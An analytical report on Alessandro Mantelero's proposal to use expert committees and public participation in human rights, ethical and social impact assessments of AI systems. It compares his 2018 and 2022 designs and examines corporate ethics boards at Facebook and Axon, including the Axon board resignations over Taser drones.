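# Alessandro Mantelero's Proposal for Expert Committees and Participation in AI Impact Assessment

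## Why law and questionnaires are not enough

Alessandro Mantelero, a professor of law and technology at the Politecnico di Torino, thinks that lawyers with a checklist cannot fully assess AI systems that use large amounts of data to make or guide decisions about people. He thinks the assessment also needs independent experts and the people whom a system affects. He published this proposal in a 2018 article and reworked it in a 2022 book, *Beyond Data*. From 2016 to 2022 he was also a scientific expert on data protection and AI for the Council of Europe, which drafted the European Convention on Human Rights.

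### Kinds of impact assessment

An impact assessment is a way to predict what a project may do to people or their surroundings while there is still time to change the project. Planners have long used the method to assess environmental damage. The assessor describes the project, looks for likely harms, judges how serious they are and proposes changes, ideally repeating these steps as the project develops.

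In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) whenever the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This requirement is broad on paper. However, Mantelero (2018) pointed out in *AI and Big Data* that the templates regulators had published dealt mainly with data quality and security, although the GDPR's preamble mentions discrimination and social disadvantage.

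A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) starts from internationally recognised rights, such as privacy, free expression and education. Companies have mostly used it for large operations such as mines, where outside assessors interview managers, experts and other interested parties, and the process can take months. Mantelero scales the method down to a single AI system. The *Human Rights Impact of AI Assessment Toolkit* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), is a recent tool of this type. It grew out of work Mantelero began with the agency, according to his account on a Politecnico di Torino page.

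Mantelero's own model, the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA), combines a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) with a separate part for ethical and social questions. He wants the expert committee in that second part.

### The argument

Mantelero begins with systems that break no law and violate nobody's rights, but that a community may still not want. A city can fill its streets with sensors, meet every legal requirement, and leave its residents wondering whether they want to live in a place run that way. He also discusses predictive policing, where a parliament may authorise software that forecasts crime, with safeguards, and some communities will still find it unacceptable. The 2018 article adds the mass use of biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, from people who have all consented.

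Some of his examples are weaker than others. He also lists software that selects university students or decides who gets an intensive-care bed, and a competent rights lawyer would have plenty of objections to either before local values came up. A rights assessment can also end a project. UNDP's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* describes a school that considered a system for profiling its students. According to the risk analysis, inaccurate profiles could label children as less capable and amplify bias over disability or social background. The school considered fixes, then dropped the plan. So probably fewer issues fall outside rights than Mantelero's list suggests, and he himself expects many AI systems to raise no social question at all. Some issues do fall outside rights, though. The residents of the sensor-filled city might prefer a different city even if they suffered no harm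 that a court would recognise.

According to Mantelero, the values behind such a preference have not been fully written into law. Legislators and judges turn some of a society's values into rights with a text, exceptions and decided cases. Other values, such as solidarity or a shared sense of how much to leave to machines, stay largely outside the law and vary by place, group and field. Mantelero expects civic participation and equal treatment to matter most in a smart city, and freedom of choice and the avoidance of harm to matter more in healthcare.

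Mantelero would still use questionnaires to gather information, but he doesn't think they can be used to interpret social values. Someone filling in an assessment form compares the system as it is with the system as it should be. For rights, charters and case law describe how it should be, so an engineer asked "Could the system treat ethnic groups differently?" can look up what counts as discrimination. An engineer asked "Does the system fit the values of the neighbourhood?" has to make up the standard as well as the answer. Mantelero's lesser complaints are that forms tend to give social matters a few vague questions, and that a company that words the questions also chooses what to leave out.

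Some field evidence only partly supports Mantelero's position. *Paper vs. practice*, a study of data professionals in Dutch public bodies, opens with a remark from April 2021. The speaker knew all about explaining algorithms and being accountable, but asked, "yes but how?" European law already contains rules on both subjects. Written standards can evidently leave people unsure how to apply them even where a legal benchmark exists, so the contrast between rights and social values seems to be a matter of degree.

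If no text contains the benchmark, somebody has to find it, and Mantelero gives this task to experts who work with the people affected, afresh for each system and place. In his human rights impact assessment (HRIA), the experts help to plan the work and grade risks against existing law. In the social part, they have to discover the values before they can apply them, and they do so through discussion rather than risk scores. This step is reasonable but incomplete, because he compares expert panels only with written guidelines and questionnaires, and shows that both need an interpreter. An elected council or a local vote could also supply a benchmark, and he has not yet given a reason to prefer a panel to either.

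### Rights first, then acceptability and substitution

In the HRESIA, assessors complete the HRIA before the social part because human rights are binding and local approval cannot make up for a violation. Cameras that single out one ethnic group in a district, for example, still violate rights even if most residents like them. Only a system that passes the HRIA goes on to the social part, where the experts examine its acceptability and substitution rate.

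Acceptability is how well a lawful AI system fits the values of the community that will live with it. The substitution rate is Mantelero's term for how far feasible alternatives, including ones without AI, could meet the same need, though he proposes no number for it. His example is a city that wants AI video surveillance to prevent crime. The experts would need to know how residents feel about living under the cameras to judge acceptability. For substitution, they would consider whether the city would do better to spend the money on social aid that prevents crime. Similarly, he thinks citizens should discuss whether to give up paper ballots before anyone designs an electronic voting system.

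Substitution is the more radical of the two ideas, since a firm that sells cameras has little reason to compare them with youth workers. It is also hard to carry out, because someone has to estimate how social aid affects crime rates and then judge how a city should spend its budget, which is ordinarily a job for politicians.

### Why not regulate through ethics?

Mantelero has four worries about regulating AI through codes of ethics, even if the missing values are ethical and social.

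Mantelero worries that ethical guidelines create uncertainty when they restate legal duties as moral ones. European law already requires privacy, product safety and non-discrimination, but a company that reads about them in an ethics charter may think they are optional. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* reports a harsher criticism, that firms "shop" for the principles that limit them least. Another problem is heterogeneity, even within the Western tradition. A developer who judges a system by its consequences and one who starts from duties can reach opposite conclusions about it. Ethical values also vary with the social setting, which Mantelero calls context dependence, and this makes a common rule even harder to write. He uses the same variation as a reason for local panels, which is consistent as long as nobody turns one panel's findings into a general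 rule.

One of Mantelero's worries is the "transplant" of medical ethics to AI, which would bring in principles designed for different problems. In the United States, committees called Institutional Review Boards vet research on human subjects. Their principles took shape after the Nazi experiments on prisoners and later medical scandals, and regulators then extended the model to social science without much thought about whether it fitted. Mantelero lists several differences between medical research and data analysis. A medical researcher begins with a hypothesis and a detailed protocol, whereas an analyst of large datasets often doesn't know in advance what will turn up. Medical experiments act on people's bodies and minds, which much social analysis doesn't do. Doctors also have a duty to do no harm, while data analysis may cause harm legitimately, as when software helps to detect a crime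 and so harms the offender.

Mantelero checked whether this had happened by going through existing reviews of AI guidelines and the main European documents, and concluded that the risk was limited. In a count by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of 84 policy documents, transparency appeared in 73 and privacy in 47, and both are already well established in law. Of the values common to most guidelines, Mantelero traced only non-maleficence (do no harm) and beneficence (do good) to ethical theory, and those are the two that come from medical ethics. The result considerably weakens his fourth worry but supports the one about uncertainty, because so many of the "ethical" principles are already legal ones. The test is limited, though. He notes that such counts give a company's charter the same weight as an intergovernmental text. Counting words in guidelines also cannot show whether a committee has copied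 medical ways of working.

### Does ethics come before law, or inside it?

Some philosophers would base the whole structure on ethics. Mantelero calls this position "ethics first" and illustrates it with *What is Data Ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016). Floridi and Taddeo want data science to advance while respecting human rights and the values of open, tolerant societies. They warn that the public may reject a project if its developers overlook ethics, as happened to care.data, a National Health Service scheme for pooling patients' records in England. They also warn that legislators who overprotect individual rights in the wrong contexts may write rules so rigid that society loses the benefits of data science. Mantelero grants that human rights have ethical roots, but he argues that legislators and courts have since defined those rights precisely, and that returning to general ethical principles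 loses this precision.

The two sides are closer than the label suggests. Floridi and Taddeo name social acceptability as a guiding principle, or "even better, social preferability", and judging preferability requires comparing alternatives, much as the substitution rate does. The main disagreement is over whether anything may outweigh a finding on rights. Floridi and Taddeo think strict protection of individual rights is sometimes a mistake, and that its drawbacks should be weighed too. In the HRESIA, a system that fails on rights never reaches the social part, however much good it might do.

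The philosopher Cansu Canca, founder of the AI Ethics Lab, raised a more awkward objection. In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019) argued that human rights give no guidance when two rights conflict, which is when people need it. For example, better diagnosis by AI serves the right to life, but the patient data needed to build the system cut into the right to privacy. If engineers can protect privacy fully, there is no conflict, and any sensible moral theory would have recommended the same fix. Otherwise, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights offers no way to choose between the two rights. A utilitarian can at least look for the least overall harm, and may then argue about where the line falls.

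One reply is that the Declaration isn't the whole of human rights law. Courts settle conflicts between rights in concrete cases, and Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* describes a context-specific approach to fairness as a hallmark of judges' work. That answers the charge that rights lead to a dead end, but it doesn't show that judges manage without ethics. Mantelero's own article supports Canca on this point. He wrote that courts and data protection authorities often leave the balancing of interests implicit in the word "proportionality", and that social values are in many cases the unspoken part of their reasoning.

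That concession complicates his sequence. If assessors need social values to balance one right against another, they need them during the HRIA, before the experts are supposed to identify them. The sequence is easiest to defend as a rule that a system that fails on rights is rejected regardless of local opinion, but the people assessing rights may still have to consult the values experts early. Mantelero does allow experts to help apply rights to the local context, so the model can accommodate this, though it makes the two parts less separate than they first appear. This fits the view of Chatham House, the London policy institute, that ethics and human rights are complementary and neither can replace the other.

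### The charge of paternalism

In 2018, Mantelero raised another objection to his own proposal. An organisation that follows the HRESIA will drop some uses of data on ethical or social grounds, including uses that some individuals would have welcomed. This raises the question of why a community's values, as experts report them, should limit what a willing adult may agree to.

Mantelero's main reply is that even willing adults often lack a real choice. They rarely understand what an AI system will do with their data, and often they cannot realistically refuse, because their friends all use one platform or few companies offer the service. He argues that a "slightly paternalistic approach" makes up for some of this lack of choice. He adds that the HRESIA is a self-assessment tool, so data controllers "remain free to decide whether and how to address" the problems it identifies, and that publishing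 the results would help users make better-informed choices.

These replies conflict. The appeal to hollow consent defends paternalism, whereas the appeal to the controller's freedom plays it down. But if an organisation is free to ignore the findings, people may be as unprotected as before. The book repeats most of the passage but omits the sentence about controllers remaining free, and it suggests the HRESIA as a candidate for a mandatory assessment. These changes strengthen the protection but make the paternalism objection harder to dismiss. People may also disagree with their neighbours for reasons other than ignorance. Someone may fully understand a face-recognition service and want it. The objection is weakest against systems that a public authority imposes, such as predictive policing, because residents usually cannot opt out of them and there is no individual choice to override.

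### When the community is divided

The argument assumes that a community has shared values for experts to find. Council of Europe guidelines of 2017, which Mantelero helped to draft and quotes in his article, refer to ethical values "commonly accepted in the relevant community or communities". But members of the same community can disagree about a technology such as predictive policing. Shopkeepers tired of burglaries might want the software, while young men in the same district who are tired of police stops might not. Both groups know the local culture from the inside, so more fieldwork would not show that one of them has misread it.

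Experts can still establish who holds which view and how strongly, and separate disagreements about fact (does the software reduce burglary?) from disagreements about value. The HRIA will already have removed the options that violate the young men's rights, so a majority cannot vote those through. Sometimes an analysis of substitutes will find something both groups can accept, perhaps better street lighting. But where the conflict persists, judging the software "acceptable" requires a rule for whose values count and by how much, and Mantelero doesn't supply one. He does quote, in a footnote, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning about handing political questions of risk to expert committees, whose members have neither the mandate nor the experience to negotiate a settlement. The experts can describe the residents' disagreement, but the decision about the software belongs to someone the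 residents can vote out.

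## The expert committee: members, tasks and powers, 2018 to 2022

Mantelero's proposal began as a demand for compulsory assessment. In *The future of consumer data protection in the E.U*, Mantelero (2014) argued that people cannot fully foresee how Big Data analysis will use their information, so asking for their consent is not enough. He called for a "multiple impact assessment" of data processing and for closer control by data protection authorities, the public regulators that enforce privacy law.

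Mantelero presented the idea at conferences in Lisbon, Amsterdam and Berlin between 2014 and 2017, where several commentators, some of them from industry, worried about the resources it would take. By 2018 he no longer proposed making the assessment mandatory. He explained that businesses saw a mandatory procedure covering social issues as too burdensome and complex, and that a voluntary one also fitted existing law better, since the GDPR covers little beyond data protection. The change was a concession to what companies would accept, and he reported no objection that a mandatory assessment would protect people poorly.

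The committee was part of the proposal by January 2017, when it appeared in the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals with regard to the processing of personal data*. Under these guidelines, an organisation whose assessment reveals a high impact on ethical values "could" set up an ad hoc ethics committee or turn to an existing one. The committee should be independent, have members with the right competence and experience, and identify the ethical values that need protection in the case at hand.

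"Could" is weaker than the wording elsewhere in the guidelines, under which organisations "shall" document their assessment and regularly review its results. Although the guidelines are not binding, two of the 50 voting members, Germany and Ireland, objected to them, and three others abstained.

In *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values*, Mantelero (2017) took the most general values from international human rights charters and added local detail from the accepted values of a community. Both are too general to guide a particular project, so the committee works out what they require of a specific use of data. He called the whole procedure a Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), the forerunner of the HRESIA.

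The same three layers appear in the work of VIRT-EU, an EU-funded project on ethics in technology design. In *First report*, Mantelero, Thobani and Esposito (2017) described the choice of values as the main challenge in building the model. Their team was searching a variety of documents, many of them legal, for these values, including those for the committee's layer. This is in some tension with the idea that experts must discover such values anew in each case.

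### The 2018 design

By 2018 Mantelero had another reason to want a committee, because companies had become social researchers. They gather data from online services and connected devices and draw conclusions about individuals and groups. Research bodies used to do this work, and Mantelero pointed out that private firms lack their ethical and scientific background. Other writers had already suggested ethics boards for companies, but he thought their proposals were too narrowly about ethics and gave the boards no common baseline, which human rights could provide.

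The HRESIA of 2018 is a voluntary self-assessment with two components, a questionnaire and an ad hoc committee. The data controller starts with the questionnaire, which helps it find the human rights issues in its project and covers public participation and the disclosure of results. In easy cases the controller can deal with the risks itself, without a committee. In harder cases the committee applies the general rights and values to the project, balances conflicting interests, and assesses the risks and how to reduce them. It may also decide that the people affected should have a say.

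The members need legal expertise, a background in ethics and sociology, and knowledge of the field where the system will operate. Their number depends on the project's complexity. They can come from inside or outside the organisation as long as they have no conflict of interest, though Mantelero expected insiders to have such conflicts more often. To spread the cost, a group of companies could share a permanent committee, or one committee could serve all the small and medium-sized firms in an area.

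The committee also reduces the work an assessment requires. A full human rights impact assessment (HRIA) needs empirical research to establish which rights matter in a place and how people there understand them. In Mantelero's scaled-down version, the experts and the questionnaire replace that research. This may save months of work, but the assessment then relies on what the experts already know, and they may decide not to consult residents at all.

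The committee's advice would not bind the data controller, but the controller could cite it to defend its decisions. The committee would have to adopt rules of procedure, document fully how it reached its conclusions, and keep the records for a period that depends on the type of data use. Data protection authorities would not approve committees or vet members in advance. But people whose data the system uses could ask an authority to examine a committee if its lack of ability or poor decisions had affected the processing.

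A favourable committee opinion is useful to a company under investigation, but an unfavourable one in its files may be evidence against it. A company that expects an unfavourable opinion therefore has a good reason not to convene a committee, and the proposal allows it to avoid doing so by deciding for itself that the case is easy.

### Advice to governments, 2018 and 2019

While the article was in press, Mantelero was also writing about AI for the Council of Europe. His June draft, *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Mantelero, 2018), compared national ethics committees with committees inside companies. National committees would issue general guidance but might interfere with existing regulators for privacy, competition or security. Company committees avoid most of that overlap.

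In an annex to the draft, Mantelero thought that committees and audits would not be sufficient safeguards in the public sector, because citizens depend on public services and have little power against the administration. He thought somebody should also ask whether the service needs AI at all. Stricter treatment of public bodies and the search for alternatives, both features of the 2022 design, already appear in this passage.

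The final report appeared with new guidelines in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). In it, Mantelero allowed a single expert in ethics and society to replace the committee where a system's consequences are less complex. This role would resemble that of a data protection officer, who advises an organisation on privacy. Mantelero also wanted mandatory rules on the appointment and quality of committee members, even though having a committee would remain voluntary.

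The guidelines, adopted on 25 January 2019, encourage developers, manufacturers and service providers to "set up and consult" independent committees of experts from a range of fields. These committees would help design systems and detect bias, a more practical job than that of the ethics committee described in the 2017 text, which would identify values. Under the guidelines, policymakers should create "appropriate mechanisms" to keep the committees independent, but the guidelines do not specify any.

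According to both the report and the guidelines, committees may matter most in fields such as predictive justice and crime detection, where secrecy makes it hard to consult the public. This is sensible up to a point, since review by a few experts who have seen the system is better than none. But the public would also rely most on the experts in these fields, where it is least able to check their work.

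### What he took from medicine and research

For his 2022 book, Mantelero studied how four kinds of existing ethics committee operate. He kept to his earlier warning against transplanting the principles of medical ethics to AI. He thought the comparison with AI was fair because many AI systems keep changing and learning after their release, which blurs the line between research and finished product. For this reason, he described some of them as a kind of "living social experiment".

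Clinical ethics committees advise hospital staff on difficult cases, train them and review hospital policies. Many are voluntary. Mantelero thought they were the closest model for AI at this early stage, because relatively few AI systems raise social concerns and a large permanent apparatus would be hard to justify. He also noted that doctors may hand their responsibility to the committee, patients often have little voice, and hospitals may give the committee too little money or attention. Some hospitals instead use Moral Case Deliberation, in which everyone involved in a decision discusses it with a facilitator who has no authority to recommend an answer. Mantelero suggested similar discussions for AI developers.

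Research ethics committees review projects at universities, hospitals and research centres. They collect information through forms and often ask one or two members to examine a case before the full committee deliberates. Mantelero noted that they usually do not review a project again once it has started. That would be a serious gap for software that may behave differently a year after approval.

The European Research Council, which funds frontier research for the EU, handles this better. Its executive agency appoints a new ethics panel for each round of assessment. Ethics officers first screen the proposals for problems the applicants missed and help choose experts who match them. The panel can clear a project, clear it with conditions, send it for deeper assessment or reject it, and checks and audits may follow during the research.

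Mantelero's account of these panels is the most detailed of the four, and much of it concerns their problems. Ethicists may resent legal rules as limits on their judgement. Experts may go easy on applicants from their own field because they share its goals. A heavy workload leaves less time for discussion and encourages the panel to settle for low standards. The ethics panel sees a project only after other experts have selected it for its scientific quality, so applicants tend to treat ethics as a "last mile" problem, and the panel has to be willing to block work that those experts rated highly.

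Clinical trials raised a related problem. Under an EU directive of 2001, a trial could begin only after an independent committee had given a favourable opinion, and the committee looked at the science and the ethics together. A regulation of 2014 lets each state confine the ethical review to matters such as consent, recruitment and compensation. Mantelero sided with the critics of this change, and concluded that AI committees should examine the technical and social sides of a project together from the earliest stages. (He still separates human rights from social values, so the assessment isn't as unified as that sounds.)

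### The 2022 design

In 2018 Mantelero treated ethical and social values mainly as an aid to interpreting human rights. In 2022 he gave them a separate social module, which follows the human rights impact assessment (HRIA). Human rights specialists work on the HRIA, and experts in social science and ethics handle the social module.

Mantelero also returned to whether committees should be mandatory. The law could require an ad hoc committee for systems that a public authority imposes on citizens, including when the authority works with a private partner, but committees for private products would remain voluntary. An administration that uses many similar systems might prefer a permanent committee, whose members learn to work together and build precedents. Ad hoc committees make it easier to find the right experts for each case, and Mantelero thought they were less exposed to political influence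 and old habits.

Mantelero saw a trade-off between appointing insiders and outsiders. A committee of mostly insiders may give too much weight to the organisation's interests. Companies sometimes cite trade secrets to defend such committees, but he replied that outsiders can sign non-disclosure agreements. On the other hand, developers may ignore outsiders who have no standing in the organisation, and insiders are better placed to see whether anyone follows the committee's advice.

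Mantelero proposed that one member of the committee, or a separate adviser on societal issues, stay in daily contact with the developers and take the most difficult questions to the full committee. He preferred someone with a broad social science background to a specialist in ethics alone. The adviser could be an employee or an outsider, but should have independent resources and report directly to top management.

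| | 2018 design | 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Voluntary questionnaire, plus an ad hoc committee in harder cases | Separate social module after the HRIA; a committee could be mandatory for public bodies and stays voluntary for firms |
| Members | Experts in law, ethics, sociology and the field concerned | Human rights experts for the HRIA; experts in social science and ethics for the social module; an independent adviser as link to developers |
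| Powers | Advice only, which the controller may cite in its defence | Advisory or binding, depending on context |
| Oversight | Documented procedures; data protection authorities can examine a committee after complaints | Documented participation, some disclosure, and monitoring through the system's life |

The 2022 account of the committee no longer includes the complaint to a data protection authority. That is a loss, because the complaint was the only way an outsider could challenge the experts themselves in the 2018 design.

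### An illustration: university admissions

Mantelero mentions university admissions software in passing. In an example invented for this report, a public university trains a program on ten years of past decisions to rank its applicants.

Under the 2018 design, university staff fill in the questionnaire and find risks to equal treatment and access to education. Because the case is difficult, a conscientious university convenes a lawyer, an ethicist, a sociologist and someone who understands admissions. They notice that the admissions program favours schools that have always sent many students, and advise the university to remove the school's name from the data and have staff read all borderline applications. The university can follow this advice and cite it if a rejected applicant complains, but it can also ignore the advice or decide not to convene a committee. The applicant could ask the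 data protection authority to examine the committee's work only if the university had convened one.

Under the 2022 design, the university finds the favouritism during the HRIA. If it amounts to unlawful discrimination, the university has to correct the program or abandon it before anyone discusses its social merits. If the university corrects it, social scientists then find out whether applicants and teachers accept ranking by software, and whether the university could do as well by hiring more readers or holding a lottery among qualified applicants. The law might require this second assessment. An adviser follows the project from the start and checks the results after each admissions round, because a program that treats applicants fairly at first may become unfair later.

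The lottery is probably the biggest difference between the two versions. The 2018 committee had to apply rights and values to the proposed use of data, so it had less reason to ask whether the university needed the program. But neither version requires the university to follow the committee's recommendations, and a law that makes it appoint a committee can still leave it free to ignore them.

### Should the advice bind?

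In 2022, Mantelero left open whether the committee's decisions should be binding. He recognised that binding decisions affect developers more strongly, but feared that developers would then feel less engaged and accountable, and would leave the social questions to the committee.

Mantelero's own examples give only limited support to his fear that developers would hand over responsibility to a committee whose decisions were binding. The clearest case of people handing over responsibility comes from clinical ethics committees, which mostly give advice, so doctors can evidently do this even when a committee has no power over them. The European Research Council's assessment is mandatory and can stop a project, yet Mantelero expected that needing a favourable result would make researchers think about ethics earlier. The danger therefore seems to depend less on whether a decision is binding than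 on whether developers take part in reaching it. The adviser and the discussions with developers that he proposed would help involve them in either case.

A stronger argument against binding decisions is that the committee has no democratic mandate. When it tells the university that its program discriminates, it is applying law made by a legislature, but if it orders the university to hold a lottery instead, it is making education policy, which nobody elected its members to do. This problem is greater in the 2022 design than in the 2018 one because the committee has wider questions to answer. It would be reasonable to make findings on rights binding and treat findings on acceptability and substitution as advice, which the organisation could reject only if it published its reasons. Neither design spells out a duty to do so.

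Mantelero observed that requiring consensus makes members of the research council's panels cooperate, since they cannot finish until they agree, while majority voting is quicker but gives them less reason to listen to each other. But consensus has a drawback when members disagree about values. If two members of the admissions committee think that ranking by software is wrong in principle, a unanimous report may leave out the disagreement that the university most needs to hear about.

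### Trials and appointments

Mantelero reported no trial of a HRESIA committee in either the 2018 article or his 2022 account of the design. At the end of 2017, he and his colleagues had a first outline of the PESIA and planned to develop it over the following year. In 2018, he called the HRESIA a blueprint and said that its questionnaire still needed testing. The evidence for the committee therefore comes from other kinds of ethics committee, which have plenty of experience with independence, workload and follow-up, but less with finding out what a community values. Mantelero noted that the values of biomedicine are largely universal, unlike those relevant to AI, so the comparison is weakest for this last task, which is also the HRESIA committee's most unusual.

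It is also unclear who would choose and pay the experts. Universities and hospitals usually appoint the members of their own research ethics committees, and Mantelero seems to expect much the same for AI, since he writes of the committee's role within the "appointing bodies". At the European Research Council, by contrast, the agency picks the panel, the applicant has no say, and agency staff check whether the applicant has overlooked a problem. Mantelero adopted the temporary panels from this model without saying who would take the agency's place. In the admissions case, a university that selects its own experts, pays their fees and decides whether to invite them back has considerable influence over them, even if every member is honest. A ministry or regulator could make the appointments instead, and a levy on the organisations that use such systems could cover the fees. When a private company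 sets up a committee voluntarily, it is much harder to see who else would appoint the experts or pay them.

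## His criticism of corporate ethics boards

Several companies had voluntarily set up ethics boards to advise, or sometimes rule, on ethical questions about their own products. Mantelero reviewed six of these boards for his 2022 book to see whether they were a good way to bring experts into the design of AI. He found useful features in several of them, but no design that he would copy whole.

### Three groups of boards

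Mantelero sorted the boards mainly by how much an outsider could learn about them. His first group consisted of the boards at Facebook and Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for the police. Both boards had named members and written procedures, and both published reports or decisions that documented the boards' effect on the companies' products.

The boards in his second group had clear tasks but unclear influence. Arena Analytics, which sells hiring software, created an advisory board in 2021, but Mantelero found no account of how the company chose the members or what effect their advice had. The software company SAP had a panel of outside experts and an internal steering committee of executives. He liked having an ethics unit inside the company, but the outside panel advised on SAP's general principles rather than on particular uses of AI. Salesforce, another software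 company, had an ethics officer and an outside council, but he could not find out who sat on the council.

IBM was his example of the third group, boards whose members are unknown. Its board consisted of senior staff, and the company did not publish a list of them or any evidence that they affected its strategy.

The groups are slightly inconsistent, because Mantelero says that the board members are known in the second group, and by that criterion Salesforce belongs with IBM. A bigger problem is that he could measure only what companies disclosed. IBM's board may have stopped several products without telling anyone. Mantelero acknowledges that the missing information limits what he can say about how well such boards work.

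### Facebook's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the board selected its first cases in October 2020. Its members come from outside the company and review disputed decisions about individual posts. The company must follow their rulings on those posts but not their policy recommendations.

Mantelero was struck by how few cases the board heard. He wrote that Facebook moderated three million posts a day and that the board reviewed seven cases in 2020, a rate he gave as 0.00023%. But he had divided a year's cases by a single day's posts. Facebook would moderate about 1.1 billion posts in a full year, so the board's share would be about 0.0000006%, which strengthens his point. The comparison is slightly unfair to the board, which worked for only the last few months of 2020. NYU Stern's *Data from a new report* (2020), which also gives the figure of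 three million, adds that moderators make about 300,000 mistakes a day, far more than a panel that hears cases one at a time could correct.

Mantelero cites the law professor Evelyn Douek's reply that a few well-chosen cases can reshape a whole service. *The Facebook Oversight Board's First Decisions* (Douek, 2021) describes how Facebook's software removed a Brazilian post with pictures of breast cancer symptoms, which the company's nudity rules allow. Facebook admitted the mistake and restored the post, but the board kept the case. Facebook also asked the board to review only the outcome and not the method, but the board recommended that Facebook tell users when software has removed their posts, let them appeal to a human, and audit the software's accuracy.

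Mantelero accepts that cases can have this effect, but he asks why it takes a board to achieve it. If the benefit is general lessons about automation or transparency, independent auditors could learn them by examining the whole moderation process. He considers such auditors more independent than a board whose members the company pays. But companies usually pay their auditors too, so the same problem would remain.

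Auditors would also struggle with some of the cases, because they can count mistakes only after somebody has decided what a mistake is. One of the first five cases was about a quotation from Joseph Goebbels, which the user had posted as a comment on Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook's internal rules treated the quotation as support for a Nazi. Whether that rule was sensible is a question about values, which neither an audit against the company's own rules nor one of the questionnaires Mantelero criticises could answer.

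His other objection, that the board takes the social network itself as given, is harder to answer. The board mostly checks whether Facebook has followed its own rules, with some attention to human rights. When he wrote, it dealt only with content moderation, not with targeted advertising or the use of personal data. Douek's example shows that the board could question the design of the moderation system, but an expert committee of the kind Mantelero wants would have to ask whether the network itself suits the people it affects.

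### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon's board was closer to what Mantelero had in mind, because it advised on products before launch. The company assessed each product for misuse, bias and wider social harms, and the board reviewed the assessment. Axon promised to explain to the board how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on. Employees concerned about how the company applied this procedure could go to an internal or an external ombudsperson.

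The board had some influence. Its members worried that a feature for collecting evidence from social media would invade privacy and let people send fake videos to the police. Axon then disconnected the feature from one of its products, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

Mantelero found three weaknesses. One was that board members had signed non-disclosure agreements, which helped them talk openly with the company but made it harder to talk with anyone else. He still recommends such agreements for the outside members of his own committees, so those committees would face the same difficulty.

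The communities that Axon's products affect also had no representatives on the board. A coalition of 42 organisations had raised this in a letter to the board in April 2018, available from the digital rights group EFF (2018). Many of the signatories represented people who had suffered police abuses, and the coalition told the board that its work would have no legitimacy unless it put such people at the centre. Finally, the board could only make recommendations, so Axon could put its business interests first whenever they conflicted with the board's advice.

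### Five requirements

From these cases Mantelero drew five requirements for the oversight of AI ethics:

- **Independence and reputation.** The members should be independent and well regarded.
- **Values-orientation.** Values should guide the board's work. He noticed that companies often mention human rights but then specify corporate principles that drive the decisions.
- **Effectiveness.** The board needs suitable staff and enough access to information to do its job.
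- **Transparency.** Outsiders should be able to see how the board works and how it affects the company's decisions.
- **Accountability.** The company should answer for what it does with the board's advice.

He says little about how to meet these requirements or what to do when they conflict. In *Beyond Data*, his slides for a talk in Oslo, Mantelero (2022) gave a similar list for his own committees. It left out values-orientation and added the involvement of stakeholders (other parties with an interest in the system) and rights-holders (the people whose rights it may affect).

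Mantelero criticises particular designs but does not reject every internal body. He thinks it important that employees can bring difficult cases to a board, and his own design includes an adviser who may be on the company's staff. He also credits Facebook's and Axon's boards with real effects on their companies' products.

Mantelero's evidence is limited, however. He covers only six companies, does not explain why he chose them, and leaves out Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He relied on public documents from 2021 and earlier, which reveal more about procedures than about arguments inside a company. These documents are enough to show that boards vary a lot and that some disclose very little, but not which weaknesses matter most in practice. The later history of the Axon and Facebook boards is more useful for that.

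### The resignations at Axon

By the spring of 2022, Axon's board had spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The company had proposed a small pilot in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need.

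On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to install Taser drones, cameras and AI-powered surveillance in schools and other public places. The board had warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance and had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings.

Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later, a count Fortune (2022) also gives. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had pleaded with Axon to pull back and that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had always known they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected their advice before. The company halted the project, as MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

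Mantelero's warning about business interests was right, but binding votes alone would not have solved the problem. The board voted on a police pilot, while Axon announced drones for schools, so even a binding vote against the pilot might not have covered the announcement. Axon's control over what the board reviewed, and when, seems to have mattered more than whether the board's votes were binding. A duty to consult the board before announcing any new use would have closed this gap, if someone outside the company could enforce it.

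The resignations also support his emphasis on reputation. Axon had ignored the members' private pleas, but it stopped the project when well-known experts were publicly resigning. Members can resign only once, however, and The Markup reported in 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones.

In September 2022 Axon merged the AI Ethics Board with its Community Advisory Coalition to form an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, according to a company announcement on TMCnet (2022). The coalition dated from 2021, and the board members who resigned said Axon had created it at their insistence. The new council includes community leaders and restorative justice advocates as well as academics, which partly addresses the 2018 letter. But it looks at only a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

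### The Oversight Board in 2025 and 2026

Facebook's board still exists and does more than it did when Mantelero reviewed it. At first, it could hear users' appeals only about posts that Facebook had removed. In September 2026, it ordered the company to take down deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. It has also begun to review how Meta disables whole accounts, which Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes as a first.

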